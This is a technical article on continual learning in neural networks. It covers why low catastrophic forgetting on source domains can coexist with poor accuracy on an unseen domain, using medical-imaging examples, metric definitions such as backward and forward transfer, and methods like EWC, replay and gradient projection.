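# Catastrophic forgetting and out-of-domain generalisation in sequentially trained neural networks: why the two measurements can disagree

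## Training on one domain after another

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of performance on earlier data when a neural network trains on later data. Out-of-domain generalisation is good performance on data from a source not used in training. Both matter to anyone who updates a network as new data come in and then uses it on data from another source. Continual learning, the study of such updating, usually assumes that little or none of the earlier data is still available.

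A typical case comes from medical imaging. A developer trains a network to detect tumour tissue in microscope images from one hospital. A second hospital then offers its images, but the first hospital's images cannot leave that hospital, so the developer continues training on the new images alone, and later does the same at a third and a fourth hospital. A fifth hospital, which has supplied no images, then wants to use the network. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Continual Learning of Domain-Invariant Representations*, recreated almost exactly this situation with Camelyon17, a public collection of lymph node images from five hospitals. Each image is a patch of 96 by 96 pixels, and the network has to decide whether the central 32 by 32 pixels contain tumour. The researchers trained on about 340,000 patches from four hospitals, one hospital at a time, and kept about 85,000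 from the fifth for the final test.

Before anyone relies on such a network, the developer needs to know whether it still works at the old hospitals, the first of which dropped out of training three updates ago, and whether it will work at the new one. It may do well at the old hospitals and badly at the new one, or the reverse. The training method that gives better results at the old hospitals may also give worse results at the new one.

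### The setting and its terms

A domain is a source of data with its own distribution but the same labels as the other domains. It can be a hospital, a camera or, in toy experiments, an angle by which researchers rotate handwritten digits. Hospitals differ in staining protocols, scanners and patients, and these differences show clearly in the data. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) tested how well a small classifier could tell which hospital a breast cancer image came from, using features extracted by pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on tissue images. With the features from two of these models, UNI and UNI2-H, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A tumour classifier could therefore use information about the hospital, but this result does not prove that it would.

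A source domain is one that the network trains on. An unseen domain is used only for testing, not for training or model selection. If a developer tries twenty settings and keeps the one that scores best at the fifth hospital, that hospital's data has influenced the network, even though none of its images were used for training. Janetzky and colleagues avoided this by setting aside 20% of the data from each source domain and using it to choose their settings.

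A held-out split is a set of examples from a source domain that are kept out of training and used for validation or testing. In-domain accuracy is measured on these splits, and out-of-domain accuracy is measured on an unseen domain. Held-out examples are new to the network, but they come from the same hospitals, scanners and laboratories as the training examples.

The plainest way to train on a sequence is sequential fine-tuning, which takes each domain in turn with no measure against forgetting. Write the source domains as D₁, D₂, …, Dₖ, where Dₛ holds nₛ labelled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), and write h(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on the input x. At step s, training starts from the weights that step s − 1 left behind and lowers the average loss L on the current domain alone:

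(1/nₛ) Σᵢ L(h(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ), with (xᵢ, yᵢ) taken from Dₛ

The earlier domains do not appear in this expression. They affect the result only through the starting point, and the loss has no term that penalises moving away from it.

Joint training lowers the loss on all source domains at once, and researchers often use it as an upper bound on what sequential training could achieve. On the fifth Camelyon17 hospital, Janetzky and colleagues measured 86.9% accuracy for sequential fine-tuning and 93.1% for URM, which had access to all four source hospitals together. The bound is only a convention, and real results sometimes exceed it. In *Attention-based Generative Latent Replay*, Kumari, Reisenbüchler and colleagues (2025) trained whole-slide classifiers to detect microsatellite instability, a tumour marker, on stomach, colorectal and uterine cancer cohorts in turn. Sequential fine-tuning ended with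 an average AUC of 0.61 across the three cohorts, and joint training with 0.66. A network trained at each step on the new cohort and all earlier ones reached 0.78. One of the three test sets contained only ten slides, so some of that difference may be noise.

### Three kinds of incremental learning

Some sequences of training data differ from the hospital case. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) sorts continual learning problems by what the network receives and what it must infer at test time. It illustrates this with Split MNIST, a toy problem that divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs and presents one pair after another.

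In task-incremental learning, the network receives the task's identity with each input, so on Split MNIST it only has to choose between the two digits of a known pair. A developer can prevent forgetting entirely by keeping a separate network for each task.

In domain-incremental learning, the classes stay the same while the domain changes, and the network is not given the domain of each input. On Split MNIST, where each domain is a pair of digits, the network has to classify every digit as even or odd. Learning to drive in different weather conditions is a more realistic example.

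In class-incremental learning, each step brings new classes, and the network must distinguish among all the classes seen so far. On Split MNIST, that means choosing among ten digits. The hard part is separating classes that never appeared together in training, such as cats from an early step and cows from a later one.

Van de Ven and colleagues write X for inputs, Y for labels and C for task or domain identities. The network learns a mapping from X × C to Y in task-incremental learning, from X to Y in domain-incremental learning, and from X to C × Y in class-incremental learning.

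The hospital sequence is domain-incremental because every site uses the same two labels, tumour and no tumour. A developer could make it task-incremental by attaching the hospital's name to each image and keeping a separate network for each hospital. This would eliminate forgetting, because training on a new hospital would not change the older networks. But the name attached to images from the fifth hospital would match none of the four networks, so the developer would have no principled way to choose among them.

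### Two research fields with separate tests

Concern about forgetting came out of research on human memory. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it answered them all correctly, then trained it on the 17 that involve a two. After a single round of training on the twos, the network no longer answered the ones correctly. It even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belong to both sets. Their second experiment imitated a study in which people memorise a list of paired items, then a second list that pairs the same cues with different answers. After the same amount of practice on the new list, people still remembered about half of the old answers, but the network remembered almost none. The network easily learned both lists when trained on them together, so the forgetting was due to the order of training rather than the material.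 Changing the number of hidden units or the learning rate did not solve the problem.

Ratcliff (1990) found the same abrupt loss in network models of recognition memory, sometimes after one exposure to new items. His networks also became worse at telling studied items from new ones as they learned more, whereas people improve.

The natural test for a model of memory is whether it retains old material after learning new material. McCloskey and Cohen tested their network on the sums it had trained on, and they had no second source of sums to try. Continual learning researchers later adopted this test but used held-out examples instead of the training examples. Adel (2025), in *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning*, describes the usual procedure as evaluating the model on a test set from every task so far. Kumari and colleagues did the same with their tumour cohorts. They motivate their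 work partly by the poor performance of slide classifiers on data from new hospitals, but by the end of each sequence their network had trained on data from every cohort in the test.

Domain generalisation, the study of performance on unseen domains, developed separately from continual learning. Its researchers train on several source domains at once and test on a domain they left out. Many of their methods are designed to find domain-invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every domain. Adel points out that these researchers don't consider retention, because only the test domain counts towards the score. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalizable Continual Learning*, describe the two fields as "traditionally studied in isolation". Researchers in domain generalisation assume that all training data is available at once, while those in continual learning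 assume that each task has the same domain in training and testing.

Each omission made sense within its own field. If every domain is present throughout training, there is no earlier domain to forget, so forgetting cannot be measured. Janetzky and colleagues note that existing techniques for finding invariant features compare several domains during the same optimisation, which is impossible once the earlier data is gone.

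The problems that continual learning researchers chose probably explain part of this. According to Adel, the most widely used settings are task-incremental and class-incremental learning. In these settings, the next task usually brings classes that the network hasn't been trained to recognise, so testing it on an unseen task would make little sense. Testing on an unseen domain is straightforward only when the classes stay fixed. Holding out a domain also shortens the training sequence, by a third for a group with three cohorts.

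Some researchers had to deal with both problems at once because hospitals could not pool their patient data. In *Federated learning in medicine*, Sheller, Edwards and colleagues (2020) trained networks to outline brain tumours in MRI scans of 210 patients from ten institutions. In the simplest arrangement, each institution trained the network on its own patients and passed it on, starting with the smallest institution. The researchers compared this single pass with repeated cycles through the institutions, and with federated learning, in which all institutions train in parallel and a server combines their updates. They also trained jointly on the pooled data. The results below are Dice scores, which measure the overlap between the network's outline and the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1.

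| Training arrangement | Held-out data, participating institutions | Institution left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass through the institutions | 0.825 | 0.785 |
| Repeated cycles, final network chosen at random | 0.824 | 0.804 |
| Repeated cycles, best network chosen | 0.853 | 0.831 |
| Federated learning | 0.857 | 0.835 |
| Pooled data | 0.862 | 0.840 |

The single pass scored 0.037 lower than pooled training on held-out data and 0.055 lower at the left-out institution. Sheller and colleagues also saw performance drop when a new institution began training, which they interpreted as catastrophic forgetting, and found that the final network strongly favoured the last institution to train. The two columns mostly agree, but the first two rows are practically tied on held-out data and differ by 0.019 at the left-out institution. That difference is smaller than the variation between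 runs, so it is at most a hint that held-out data can miss differences in performance at a new institution.

The columns are also not strictly comparable, because the networks in the last column trained on nine institutions instead of ten. One institution held 88 of the 210 patients. Leaving it out removes the most training data, and it also has the most weight in the average. Some of the drop between the columns therefore comes from the smaller training set rather than from testing on an unfamiliar hospital.

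A network that forgets nothing could still fail at the fifth hospital. Suppose the tumour network had learned to identify tumours by a tint in the stain that happens to accompany them at all four source hospitals. Held-out patches from those hospitals carry the same tint, so the network would keep scoring well on them after every update, and its developer would record very little forgetting. The network could still fail badly at a fifth hospital with a different stain. Low forgetting shows that a network has kept what it learned, but not whether what it learned works at other hospitals. Sheller and colleagues cite work by Zech and colleagues, who found that imaging models can learn confounding factors tied to an institution, score well on held-out data from that institution, and then perform poorly on data from elsewhere.

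## How forgetting and transfer are calculated

Researchers calculate nearly all measures of forgetting and transfer from one table, which lists a network's accuracy on every domain after every stage of training. The usual version has no column for domains outside the training sequence, such as a new hospital. A network that identifies tumours by the tint of the stain can therefore have excellent accuracy in the table.

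### The accuracy matrix

The table comes from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017). They assumed access to a test set for every task in the sequence. Each time their network finished a task, they tested it on all the tasks, including those it had not yet been trained on. Here, T is the number of source domains (k in the earlier training formula), and R(t,i) is the accuracy on the held-out split of domain i after training on domain t. Each row of the matrix R corresponds to one stage of training, and each column to one domain.

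The original matrix has T rows and T columns. An additional column u holds out-of-domain accuracy, where R(t,u) is the accuracy on an unseen domain after training on domain t. The percentages below are invented. They describe a network that trains on three domains and sorts images into three equally common classes, so guessing would score about 33%.

| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Unseen domain u |
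|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on domain 1 | 90 | 62 | 58 | 64 |
| After training on domain 2 | 86 | 90 | 66 | 74 |
| After training on domain 3 | 80 | 84 | 90 | 70 |

The diagonal entries (90, 90 and 90) give the accuracy on each domain just after the network has trained on it. Entries below the diagonal show its accuracy on domains it trained on earlier. Accuracy on domain 1, for example, falls from 90% to 86% and then to 80%. Entries above the diagonal show its accuracy on domains it will train on later. Column u has no diagonal entry because the network never trains on that domain.

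An entry is meaningful only if the network has not trained on the test examples. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022), a continual learning benchmark built from real-world images, has a streaming version in which each test set later becomes a training set. In that version, only the entries above the diagonal are still fair tests, and the benchmark reports no measure of forgetting.

### Measures of retention

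Final average accuracy is the mean of the source-domain entries in the last row:

ACC = (1/T) Σᵢ R(T,i), for i = 1, …, T

For the network above, this is (80 + 84 + 90)/3, or 84.7%. Backward transfer compares the last row with the diagonal:

BWT = (1/(T − 1)) Σᵢ [R(T,i) − R(i,i)], for i = 1, …, T − 1

The sum leaves out domain T because no training follows it. Accuracy fell by 10 points on domain 1 and by 6 points on domain 2, so backward transfer is −8. A positive value would mean later training had improved accuracy on earlier domains. Some researchers reverse the subtraction. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026), for example, reports "negative backward transfer", for which lower values are better.

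Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, objected that backward transfer ignores everything between the first measurement and the last. They gave the example of a task on which accuracy is 0.7 at first, then 0.8, 0.6 and finally 0.5 as three more tasks follow. Backward transfer puts the loss at 0.2, although the network had reached 0.8 and so lost 0.3. Their own forgetting measure starts from the best earlier accuracy:

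F = (1/(T − 1)) Σᵢ [maxₜ R(t,i) − R(T,i)], for i = 1, …, T − 1 and t = 1, …, T − 1

The maximum runs over values that include the diagonal entry, so F is never smaller than −BWT. The two are equal when accuracy on each domain was highest immediately after training on it, as in the matrix above, where F is 8. Chaudhry and colleagues take the maximum over all earlier stages, even those before the network trained on domain i, while *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity* starts at the stage when the network trained on that domain. The choice matters only if the network did better on a domain before training on it than at any point between then and the last stage.

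Other variants average over all stages of training. Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues (2018) argued in *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting* that performance matters at every stage, not only at the end, so they average R(t,i) − R(i,i) over all entries below the diagonal. This gives −6.7 for the network above. *The CLEAR Benchmark* defines backward transfer as the plain mean of the entries below the diagonal, with nothing subtracted, which gives 83.3. The same network therefore has a backward transfer of −8, −6.7 or 83.3, depending on the formula. The first two are changes in accuracy and the third is a level of accuracy, so readers can't compare values across papers without checking the definitions.

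### Why backward transfer does not determine accuracy

A short derivation shows how backward transfer and final average accuracy are related. Let LA be the mean of the diagonal entries, that is, the mean accuracy on each domain when the network first learned it. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) calls this quantity learning accuracy. Now add and subtract R(i,i) for every domain in the formula for final average accuracy:

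ACC = (1/T) Σᵢ R(i,i) + (1/T) Σᵢ [R(T,i) − R(i,i)], for i = 1, …, T

The first part is LA. In the second part, the term for domain T is zero, and the remaining terms add up to (T − 1) × BWT. Therefore:

ACC = LA + ((T − 1)/T) × BWT

For the network above, 90 + (2/3) × (−8) = 84.7, as before. Backward transfer measures only the change in accuracy, so it can be zero whether the final average accuracy is 95% or 35%.

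Lopez-Paz and Ranzato recommend that, if two models have similar final average accuracy, the one with higher backward and forward transfer should be preferred. But the identity implies that if final average accuracy is equal, the model with higher backward transfer must have had lower learning accuracy. Suppose one network learns each of three domains to 90% and stays there, while another learns each to 96% and then loses an average of 9 points on the first two. Both end with an average accuracy of 90%, but the first is preferable under the recommendation. That makes sense if many more domains are coming, since the second network will probably keep losing accuracy, but on the three domains so far they are equally good.

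*CL-VISTA* (2026), a benchmark for video language models, describes learning accuracy as an empirical upper bound on performance. By the identity, this holds only when backward transfer is zero or negative. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method had a backward transfer of +5 points on rotated digits after a single pass through the data, so its final accuracy was higher than its learning accuracy.

No term in the identity comes from column u, so learning accuracy, backward transfer and final average accuracy would stay the same even if every entry in that column changed.

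### Three methods in three different orders

Suppose a developer compares three training methods on the same three source domains and the same unseen domain. Method A scores 95% on each source domain right after training on it, and 94%, 94% and 95% on the three domains at the end of training. Method B produced the matrix above. Method C scores 35% on every source domain throughout.

| Method | Learning accuracy | Backward transfer | Final average accuracy | Final accuracy on the unseen domain |
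|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | −1 | 94.3 | 40 |
| B | 90 | −8 | 84.7 | 70 |
| C | 35 | 0 | 35 | 33 |

The methods rank C, A, B from best to worst on backward transfer. Method C comes first because it barely learned anything, so it had little to forget. The ranking is A, B, C on final average accuracy and B, A, C on the unseen domain. Method B scores 30 points higher than method A there, even though it forgets eight times as much.

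Method C is an extreme case, but milder versions occur in practice. When Lopez-Paz and Ranzato gave each of 20 digit-rotation tasks its own small network, backward transfer was zero and final average accuracy was 56%. When the tasks shared a network except for its input layer, backward transfer was −2 points, but final average accuracy was 76%. Final average accuracy therefore reveals this problem, but method A's problem is harder to notice because method A does very well on every measure that uses only source domains.

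Chaudhry and colleagues propose judging a method by its performance on past and present tasks "in the hope that this will reflect" its behaviour on future, unseen ones. The formulas give no support for that hope, since method A's other three numbers would be the same if it scored 90% on the unseen domain instead of 40%. Experiments are needed to find out how often the measurements disagree in this way for real methods.

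### Corrections to the standard measures

Researchers have proposed several corrections, each of which addresses a particular defect. One defect is that a method like C can get a perfect forgetting score. Chaudhry and colleagues pair their forgetting measure with intransigence, the inability to learn new tasks. They train a reference network on all the data up to and including domain i, measure its accuracy a*ᵢ on domain i, and subtract the accuracy of the sequentially trained network:

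Iᵢ = a*ᵢ − R(i,i)

If the reference network scored 96% on each domain, intransigence would be 1 point for method A, 6 for B and 61 for C. Chaudhry and colleagues expect a trade-off between forgetting and intransigence, because a method that keeps the network close to its old behaviour will forget less but learn new tasks less well.

Performance at the end of the sequence can also be compared with that of a network trained jointly, on all the data at once. *Unveiling the Anomalies in an Ever-Changing World* (2024), a benchmark for finding anomalies in images, reports the difference because a model may forget little and still perform far below a jointly trained one. *Continual Learning for Robotics* (2019) describes a ratio, Ω, which is 1 when the sequentially trained network performs as well as the jointly trained one. It can exceed 1 if the jointly trained network performs worse.

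A different defect concerns scale. A loss of 10 points counts the same whether accuracy falls from 90% to 80% or from 40% to 30%. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) therefore also reports relative forgetting, which divides the loss by the accuracy when the network learned the task:

[R(i,i) − R(T,i)] / R(i,i)

The first of these losses is then 11% and the second 25%. This calculation makes tasks of different difficulty easier to compare, but method C still gets a perfect score of zero. For measures such as prediction error, where lower is better, the numerator changes sign.

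A further correction applies when the number of classes grows. Michel, Chierchia and colleagues (2023), in *New metrics for analyzing continual learners*, considered a classifier that guesses at random through five tasks, each adding two classes. Its accuracy on the first task falls from 50% with two classes to 25%, 16.7%, 12.5% and finally 10% as the number of classes rises to ten. The standard formula gives this classifier an average forgetting of 16 points, although it never learned anything. Michel and colleagues correct for this by dividing a method's average accuracy and its forgetting by those of the random classifier, then scaling the results to a maximum of 1. For accuracy, this means multiplying the average after task t by the number of classes so far and dividing by the final number of classes.

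The correction has no use in the hospital case. The two classes stay the same throughout, so the multiplier for accuracy is always 1. The random classifier's expected accuracy also stays the same, so its forgetting is zero and rescaling forgetting would require division by zero. Even when the number of classes grows, Michel and colleagues' rescaled values equal the ordinary ones at the end of training, so they help to interpret the course of training but cannot change the final ranking.

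All these corrections work with accuracy on source domains. None of them would reveal that method A scores 40% on the unseen domain.

### Forward transfer

Forward transfer looks like a better candidate, because it uses entries above the diagonal. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define it as the accuracy on each domain just before the network trains on it, minus the accuracy bᵢ of a randomly initialised network:

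FWT = (1/(T − 1)) Σᵢ [R(i−1,i) − bᵢ], for i = 2, …, T

With bᵢ at 33% for every domain, method B has a forward transfer of (29 + 33)/2, or 31 points. Each domain is new to the network when the network is tested on it. The developer also does not have to hold out a source domain from training to measure forward transfer, which is a considerable advantage when only three or four hospitals have data.

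Forward transfer uses no entry from the last row of the accuracy matrix. With three domains, it uses accuracies measured after training on domain 1 and again after domain 2. The developer will deploy the network only after it has trained on domain 3, which may change it a great deal. Final accuracy on an unseen domain, by contrast, is measured on the deployed network.

Forward transfer is based on accuracy on the next domain before the network trains on it. Because the network later trains on that domain, its data may also influence the choice of settings. Janetzky and colleagues, for example, chose their settings using data from all the source domains. If they had then measured forward transfer to the second source domain, data from that domain would already have helped to select the settings.

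The next domain may also be easier than the one where the network will finally be used. In Janetzky and colleagues' version of rotated digits, the source domains are rotated by 0, 15, 30 and 45 degrees, and the unseen domain by 75 degrees. Forward transfer would only measure the 15-degree steps between source domains, but the unseen domain is 30 degrees beyond the last of them. In the invented example, suppose that method A scores 70% on domain 2 and 72% on domain 3 just before training on them, because those domains resemble domain 1. Its forward transfer would then be 38 points, higher than method B's 31, although method B does far better on the unseen domain.

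The entry R(T−1,T) comes closest to a proper out-of-domain test. It is the score a developer would get by holding out domain T and stopping training after domain T−1, provided that domain T played no part in choosing the settings. Averaging this entry with the earlier ones obscures that score.

Forward transfer also has several definitions. *Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* subtracts the model's accuracy before any training in the sequence, which can be well above guessing for a pretrained model. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues take the mean of all entries above the diagonal and subtract nothing, as does *FreeMOCA* (2026), a study of malware classification. When Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues applied this measure to a sequence of tasks with ten new image classes each, all five training strategies scored exactly 0.1, the rate for guessing among ten classes. The measure could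 not separate the strategies because none of them could recognise classes that had not yet appeared. *Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning* (2023) mainly uses "forward transfer" to mean accuracy on new tasks after training on them. These accuracies are the diagonal of the matrix and involve no unfamiliar data.

### Accuracy and forgetting on an unseen domain

Final out-of-domain accuracy is a single entry, R(T,u). Janetzky and colleagues report this number, averaged over three training runs, and give backward transfer on the source domains separately. If there are several unseen domains, one can take the mean or the minimum of their entries. Yan and colleagues use both summaries, but their "out-domain accuracy" can include domains the network has trained on. In their setting, each task brings new classes and takes its training images from one domain. If the first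 task uses photographs and the second uses clip art of other objects, accuracy on clip art of the first task's objects counts as out-domain. Only their separate measure for "completely unseen" domains corresponds to column u.

The last row shows how well the network does on the unseen domain, but not whether it used to do better. Later training can erode performance on a domain that the network never trained on, just as it can on earlier source domains. Backward transfer cannot detect this, because its formula needs a diagonal entry and column u has none. The peak-based measure of Chaudhry and colleagues needs only an earlier maximum, so it carries over directly:

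Fᵤ = maxₜ R(t,u) − R(T,u), for t = 1, …, T − 1

For method B, Fᵤ is 74 − 70, or 4 points, so the network was slightly better on the unseen domain before its last update. To calculate Fᵤ, a developer has to test on the unseen domain after every stage, without using the results to decide when to stop or which settings to keep. Like backward transfer, Fᵤ measures a change rather than a level, so a network that guessed throughout would score about zero. Fᵤ is therefore only useful together with R(T,u).

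Some recent work includes measurements of this kind. Yan and colleagues average the drop from peak to final accuracy over all combinations of tasks and domains, including those that never occurred in training. This average mixes the drops on familiar and unfamiliar domains. *TFGN* (2026), a study of continued pretraining for language models, keeps some text domains for evaluation only and compares perplexity on them, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, after the first and last training phases. This gives the net change, so any improvement gained and then lost in between would not show.

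Michel, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked such a column in *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains*. They trained a student network to imitate a series of teacher networks, one after another, on small photographs in 20 categories. The first teacher had trained on domains 0 and 1, the second on 0 and 2, and the third on 0 and 3. In one experiment, the student received images only from domain 0 and domain 4, which no teacher had trained on. Its accuracy on domain 1 was 77% after the first teacher, 43% after the second and 49% after the third, so Fᵤ was about 28 points. Accuracy on domain 0, whose images were present throughout, fell by less than 1 point. Michel and colleagues call the loss on domain 1 "unseen knowledge forgetting". However, only the student had not seen domain 1. The first teacher had trained on it, and the student acquired some of that knowledge by imitation.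 The loss on an unseen domain could be much smaller when a network learns directly from labelled data.

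## How a new domain overwrites an old one

A network has one set of weights, and training on each domain changes them. When the tumour network trains on images from its second hospital, the training changes the same weights that the network uses to classify images from the first. Whether this improves or worsens performance on the first hospital's images depends on how the same change affects each domain's loss.

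### Interference between gradients

The gradient of a domain's loss lists the loss's derivatives with respect to the weights. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a training step moves the weights a short distance the opposite way. Let A be the old domain, B the new one, and g(A) and g(B) their gradients at the current weights θ. A step on the new domain replaces θ with θ − η g(B), where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, the old domain's loss then changes by

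ΔL(A) ≈ −η g(A) · g(B)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. Training on B also lowers the loss on A if the dot product is positive, and raises it if the dot product is negative. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, call the positive case transfer and the negative case interference. They define both for pairs of examples, but the condition is the same for whole domains.

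In an invented network with only two weights, the loss gradients are g(A) = (1, 2) on domain A and g(B) = (−3, 1) on domain B. Their dot product is −3 + 2 = −1. With a learning rate of 0.01, one gradient step on B lowers the loss on B by about 0.1 and raises the loss on A by about 0.01.

Interference requires shared weights, because if the two domains relied on separate weights, every product in the sum would be zero. Riemer and colleagues point out that separate weights would also rule out transfer. Losing transfer would be a serious problem on unseen domains, because a network can only do well on them by using weights it learned elsewhere.

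By the same approximation, the loss on an unseen domain u changes by −η g(u) · g(B). Since g(u) · g(B) can be positive while g(A) · g(B) is negative, a single step can both cause forgetting and improve out-of-domain performance.

The approximation leaves out curvature, which matters when training switches from A to B. By the end of training on A, g(A) is usually close to zero, and so is the dot product. The first steps on B therefore cause little first-order increase in the loss on A. The loss rises because its curvature makes g(A) grow again as the weights move further from the old minimum.

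*Affect and Effect* (2026) examined interference in classifiers that learn to recognise emotions from the brain recordings of one person after another, a setting much like the hospital sequence. Gradients from successive people still interfered when a penalty limited changes to the important weights. The researchers argue that this also limits generalisation, because the gradients do not converge on a representation shared across people.

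### Penalties, replay and projection

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) uses curvature to decide which weights to protect. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, store the weights θᴬ that the network has after training on A, and then train on B with the loss

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σⱼ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θᴬⱼ)²

The sum runs over all weights, and λ sets how much the old domain counts. Fⱼ, a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, is the average squared derivative, with respect to weight j, of the log-probability the network gives to a label. It is large if a small change in weight j would alter the network's predictions on A. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a set of springs that hold the weights near their old values, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more.

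The penalty comes from Bayes' rule. If A and B are independent data sets, then

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B)

The first term on the right is minus the loss on B, and the last does not depend on θ, so p(θ | A) contains everything the network has learned from A. This distribution is too complicated to calculate, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it by a Gaussian centred on θᴬ, with the Fisher entries as its precisions. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, which gives the penalty. Near a minimum, the Fisher matrix equals the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, so the penalty estimates how far the loss on A has risen. The estimate gets worse as the weights move away from θᴬ, and it ignores interactions between weights.

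Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. An equal penalty on every weight reduced forgetting but constrained the network too much to learn the next task, while EWC let it learn new tasks and retain old ones. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting on shuffled and rotated digits but made the network slightly worse at learning new tasks. The Fisher entries measure only how much the network relies on each weight in domain A, so EWC also protects weights that carry domain-specific cues.

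Replay stores some examples from earlier domains and mixes them into later training. Each step then combines g(B) with an estimate of g(A), so if the loss on the old domain rises, its gradient counteracts the rise. Riemer and colleagues choose the stored examples by reservoir sampling. After the network has seen N examples, each is in memory with probability equal to the memory size divided by N, so the memory resembles the whole history rather than the latest domain. Their own method also rewards positive dot products between the gradients of different examples, which is meant to make later training interfere less with earlier learning.

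Replay is often impossible for the hospital network because the first hospital cannot share its images. With EWC, the developer needs to pass on only the weights and their Fisher entries, not the images.

Gradient projection changes the step itself. In Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use stored examples to calculate a gradient for every earlier domain. If none of these has a negative dot product with g(B), the step goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise, GEM replaces g(B) with the nearest vector that satisfies all the constraints. With a single earlier domain, that vector is

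g̃ = g(B) − [g(A) · g(B) / g(A) · g(A)] g(A)

For the two-weight network, this gives the step (−2.8, 1.4). Its dot product with g(A) is zero, so it does no first-order damage to A. Its dot product with g(B) is 9.8, compared with 10 for the original step, so it keeps nearly all the progress on B.

Other methods always remove the part of the step that lies along stored gradients. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) shows that any remaining change in the old loss is then proportional to η², provided the stored directions include the old domain's gradient. But these methods also prevent any first-order improvement on old domains, which GEM allows. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) describes allowing this improvement as one of GEM's main advantages, but cautions that GEM's constraints accumulate and may leave little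 room to learn after many tasks. GEM is also slow because it recalculates the old gradients at every step.

Projection can help or harm performance on an unseen domain. Suppose g(u) is (−2, −5) in the two-weight network. Its dot product is 1 with the original step and −1.4 with the projected one, so protecting A turns an improvement on the unseen domain into a decline. If g(u) is (1, 1), the dot products are −2 and −1.4, so projection reduces the damage. A developer can't tell which case applies without data from the unseen domain.

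### The stability gap

The accuracy matrix has one row for each completed domain, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes during training on the next one. In *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested networks after every training step. Accuracy on earlier tasks dropped sharply just after each switch to a new task, then recovered partly or completely. They called this drop the stability gap and found it with replay, GEM, EWC and distillation, which penalises changes in the network's outputs.

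The gap can be much larger than the final loss of accuracy. De Lange and colleagues trained a network with replay on three sets of rotated digits. When they increased the rotation between successive domains from 10 to 80 degrees, final average accuracy fell by only 6.6 points, but the lowest accuracy on each earlier domain, averaged over those domains, fell from 94.3% to 69.2%. This matters if anyone uses the network while it is still training.

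De Lange and colleagues explain the gap by splitting the gradient into a part that improves performance on the new task and a part that preserves performance on the old ones. The second part is close to zero when training switches to the new task. With replay, the network already fits the stored examples well, so they produce almost no gradient. With EWC, the weights are still at θᴬ, where the penalty and its gradient are exactly zero. The new task therefore determines almost all of the weight change until the old loss or the penalty has grown. Under replay, some of the old-task performance that appears to have been retained has actually been lost and relearned.

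This explanation fits GEM less well, because GEM's constraints depend on the angles between gradients, not their lengths. De Lange and colleagues thought GEM might avoid the gap, but its gap was larger than replay's on a sequence of digit pairs. They only partly explain why.

Missing data cannot be the whole cause of the stability gap either. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) found this drop and recovery in performance even when all earlier data stayed in training. Its method reduced the gap but did not improve final performance. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, 2026) found the same pattern in agents that learn by trial and error.

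*STABLE* (2026) reports a more lasting benefit from controlling the early phase. Its optimiser pulls the weights back towards their inherited values when they drift too far, and relaxes the pull once training settles. In long sequences of image and image-text tasks, the optimiser improved both retention and zero-shot transfer (performance on tasks the model was not trained on). Limiting drift probably helps transfer more when the inherited weights come from broad pretraining than from training on a single hospital's data.

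De Lange and colleagues tracked accuracy on tasks the network had already trained on, so their results don't show whether accuracy on an unseen domain drops and recovers in the same way.

### A linear model

A linear model makes it possible to calculate forgetting and out-of-domain error exactly. Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, study a sequence of regression problems under these assumptions:

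- Each domain t has a vector wₜ of p true weights, and its labels are y = x · wₜ plus independent Gaussian noise with variance σ².
- Each domain supplies n training examples, and p is larger than n + 1.
- All input features are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, in every domain.
- Training on each domain continues until the model fits all n examples exactly, and it reaches the solution closest to the previous weights.

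Let θₜ be the model's weights after training on domain t. Lin and colleagues measure the error on domain i as ‖θₜ − wᵢ‖², the squared distance between the model's weights and the true weights wᵢ for that domain. This equals the expected squared prediction error on new, noise-free examples from domain i.

The derivation starts from a single update. The n training inputs span an n-dimensional subspace of the p-dimensional weight space. Let Pₜ be the projection onto it. Without noise, training replaces the part of the weights inside this subspace with the corresponding part of wₜ and leaves the rest alone:

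θₜ = (I − Pₜ) θₜ₋₁ + Pₜ wₜ

Now subtract any fixed vector v from both sides:

θₜ − v = (I − Pₜ)(θₜ₋₁ − v) + Pₜ (wₜ − v)

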